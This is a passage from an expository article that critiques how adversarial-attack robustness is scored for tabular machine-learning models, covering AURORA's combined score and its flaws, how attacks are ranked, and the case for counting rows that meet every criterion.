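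A table with only numerical features can have the opposite problem. If every median is zero, which can happen with financial data, then T is also zero. Any change then exceeds the threshold, and the last line of the formula gives a multiplier of exactly zero. The formula is supposed to keep non-zero results above zero.

The discount can also miss invalid rows. The penalty applies only above the threshold, but changing (1, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 0) produces an impossible category at a distance of 1. AURORA also checks only the one-hot columns, not relations between features. For example, a connection reset is a TCP event, so a row that combines it with UDP describes impossible traffic even though each category is valid by itself. Silva and colleagues plan to add checks for such relations.

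AURORA also bases its multiplier on the median distance of an attack's examples, so the same multiplier applies to all of them. If 51 of 100 examples have a distance of 2 and the other 49 have a distance of 147, the median is 2 and all 100 count in full. Using a separate multiplier for each example would prevent this.

### Worse attacks, higher score

The final score is

score = 100 − (adjusted targeted success rate + adjusted share of changed predictions + loss of accuracy) / 3.

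The loss of accuracy is relative to clean accuracy, so a fall from 99.3% to 11.3% counts as a loss of 88.6%. AURORA labels scores from 61 to 80 "robust" and scores above 80 "very robust". It calculates a standard score from the average over all attacks, and a worst-case score from the highest value of each of the three measures.

Silva and colleagues scored the same CatBoost model twice. One set of attacks respected the format of the table, and the other consisted of the original versions, including the HopSkipJump run above. The model scored 65 with the suitable attacks and 83 with the unsuitable ones. In the worst case, the scores were 13 and 73:

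| Worst case | Suitable attacks | Unsuitable attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted targeted success rate | 84.5% | 0.14% |
| Adjusted share of changed predictions | 89.2% | 0.12% |
| Loss of accuracy (not adjusted) | 88.6% | 81.1% |
| Score | 13 | 73 |

AURORA rated the same model "not robust" with one set of attacks and "robust" with the other. The discount treats an attack with unusable examples as if the model had resisted it, although the test has shown very little either way. Silva and colleagues say the higher scores reflect how a user could misjudge a model after testing it with inappropriate attacks, and they warn against taking the scores as an absolute measure of its robustness. But a user who sees only a score of 83 and the label "very robust" can't tell that the attacks were inappropriate.

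Nearly all of the 27 points lost in the unsuitable worst case come from the loss of accuracy, which AURORA doesn't discount. If the adjusted rates are close to zero, the score can't fall below about 67, even if the model gets every row wrong. Discounting the loss of accuracy too would be more consistent but would raise the score from 73 to 99.9.

The standard score also averages in attacks that fail, so anyone could raise it by adding more attacks that don't work. ZOO, an attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs, found no adversarial examples, which is unsurprising for a model built from decision trees. A plain average over the suitable attacks gives a score of about 66, close to the published 65. Without ZOO, the average would be about 54, and the label would drop from "robust" to "moderately robust".

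Two of the three measures in the score also overlap. When a model is right 99.3% of the time, nearly every prediction an attack changes goes from right to wrong. For the best attack, the two figures were 89.2% and 88.6%, so two-thirds of the score measured almost the same thing.

For the boundary attack with valid categories, the published share of changed predictions after adjustment, 10.2%, is probably a mistake. The share before adjustment is 9.4%. The multiplier can't be larger than 1, and at a distance of 2.0 it is exactly 1, so both figures should be the same. The paper also lists the model's predictions before and after this attack, and 94 of the 1,000 changed, which matches the 9.4%. Correcting the 10.2% would hardly affect the score.

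### How the order changes

Averaging different measures can also give a good score to attacks that barely work. The table below ranks the attacks that Itzhakev and colleagues ran against the gradient boosting model on the Hate data, from best (1) to worst (4) for the attacker. An equals sign marks a tie, and the anomaly rate comes from the isolation forest.

| Attack | Success | L0 | L2 | Queries | Anomaly rate |
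|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | 1= | 3= | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| HopSkipJump | 1= | 3= | 1 or 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Transfer, important columns | 3 | 1= | 2= or 1= | 1= | 1 |
| Transfer, random columns | 4 | 1= | 2= or 1= | 1= | 2 |

The L2 ranks are uncertain because the paper describes them in two ways. It reports that HopSkipJump, a query-based attack, usually had a lower median distance than most of the transfer attacks, but when summarizing the statistical tests, it reports that query-based attacks made larger changes under both L0 and L2.

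The two attacks with the highest success rate changed the most features, and one of them also needed the most queries. The transfer attack on important columns comes first when the five ranks are added up, and the one on random columns comes second, whichever L2 order is right. But the random version fooled this model on only 13.7% of rows, while HopSkipJump, in third place, fooled it on every row.

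The sum favours weak attacks because four of the five measures give better scores for smaller changes or fewer queries. Submitting the original row unaltered would change no features, use one query and look ordinary. It would come last on success but first or joint first on nearly everything else, so it would rank first overall.

Multiplication prevents this, since an attack with no successes has an IDSR of zero. But ratios can still reward giving up early. Dyrmishi and colleagues mention a measure that divides success by running time. By that measure, an attack that fools the model on 1% of rows in one second scores higher than one that fools it on 90% in 100 seconds.

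### One number or several

The best argument for combining the measures into one score is that someone eventually has to make a decision. A bank that tests its fraud model before each update has to decide whether to release the new version, and a list of eight measures doesn't give a yes-or-no answer. Silva and colleagues complain that existing software leaves users to choose and interpret the metrics. Fixing the score in advance also makes it harder for researchers to try several measures and emphasise the one on which their attack does best.

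A combined score needs weights, and people may not agree on them. A bank testing its own model can ignore how many queries an attack needs, while a fraudster who gets one attempt cares a great deal about being caught. AURORA gives its three measures equal weight without explaining why. In TabAttackBench, He and colleagues report success and imperceptibility separately, which leaves the weighting to the reader.

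Separate measures can still show that one attack is better than another without weights. In the table above, the transfer attack on important columns does at least as well as the random version on success, L0, queries and anomaly rate, so the only reason to prefer the random version would be a smaller L2 distance. The boundary attack and HopSkipJump can't be ranked this way, because HopSkipJump has the lower anomaly rate but needs far more queries.

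But separate rates don't show how many examples meet every criterion at once, as a combined count does. Suppose that out of 100 altered rows, 60 fool the model, 60 obey the rules and 60 pass an anomaly test. The number that do all three could be anything from zero to 60. No weighting of the three rates can recover that number, so evaluators have to count the rows that meet all three criteria.

Counting the adversarial examples that meet every condition is easier to defend than a weighted average when each condition is a real requirement. The count needs cutoffs, such as how unusual a row may look, and reporting results at two or three cutoffs would show how much the choice matters. A combined score can also reasonably be expressed in money, as in Kireev and colleagues' measure of utility, because gains and costs already share a unit.

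A low count can still mean either that the model is robust or that the attack was unsuitable, which is the ambiguity behind AURORA's score of 83. Reporting how many rows remain after each condition helps to tell the two apart. Here are two invented attacks with the same final count:

| Rows remaining | Attack P | Attack Q |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 100 | 100 |
| Fooled the model | 3 | 90 |
| Also obeyed the rules | 2 | 2 |
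| Also passed the anomaly test | 2 | 2 |

Attack P rarely fooled the model, so either the model is robust or P is weak. Attack Q fooled it on 90 rows, but nearly all of them were invalid. The bank should therefore try an attack that enforces the validity rules during its search before it trusts the model.
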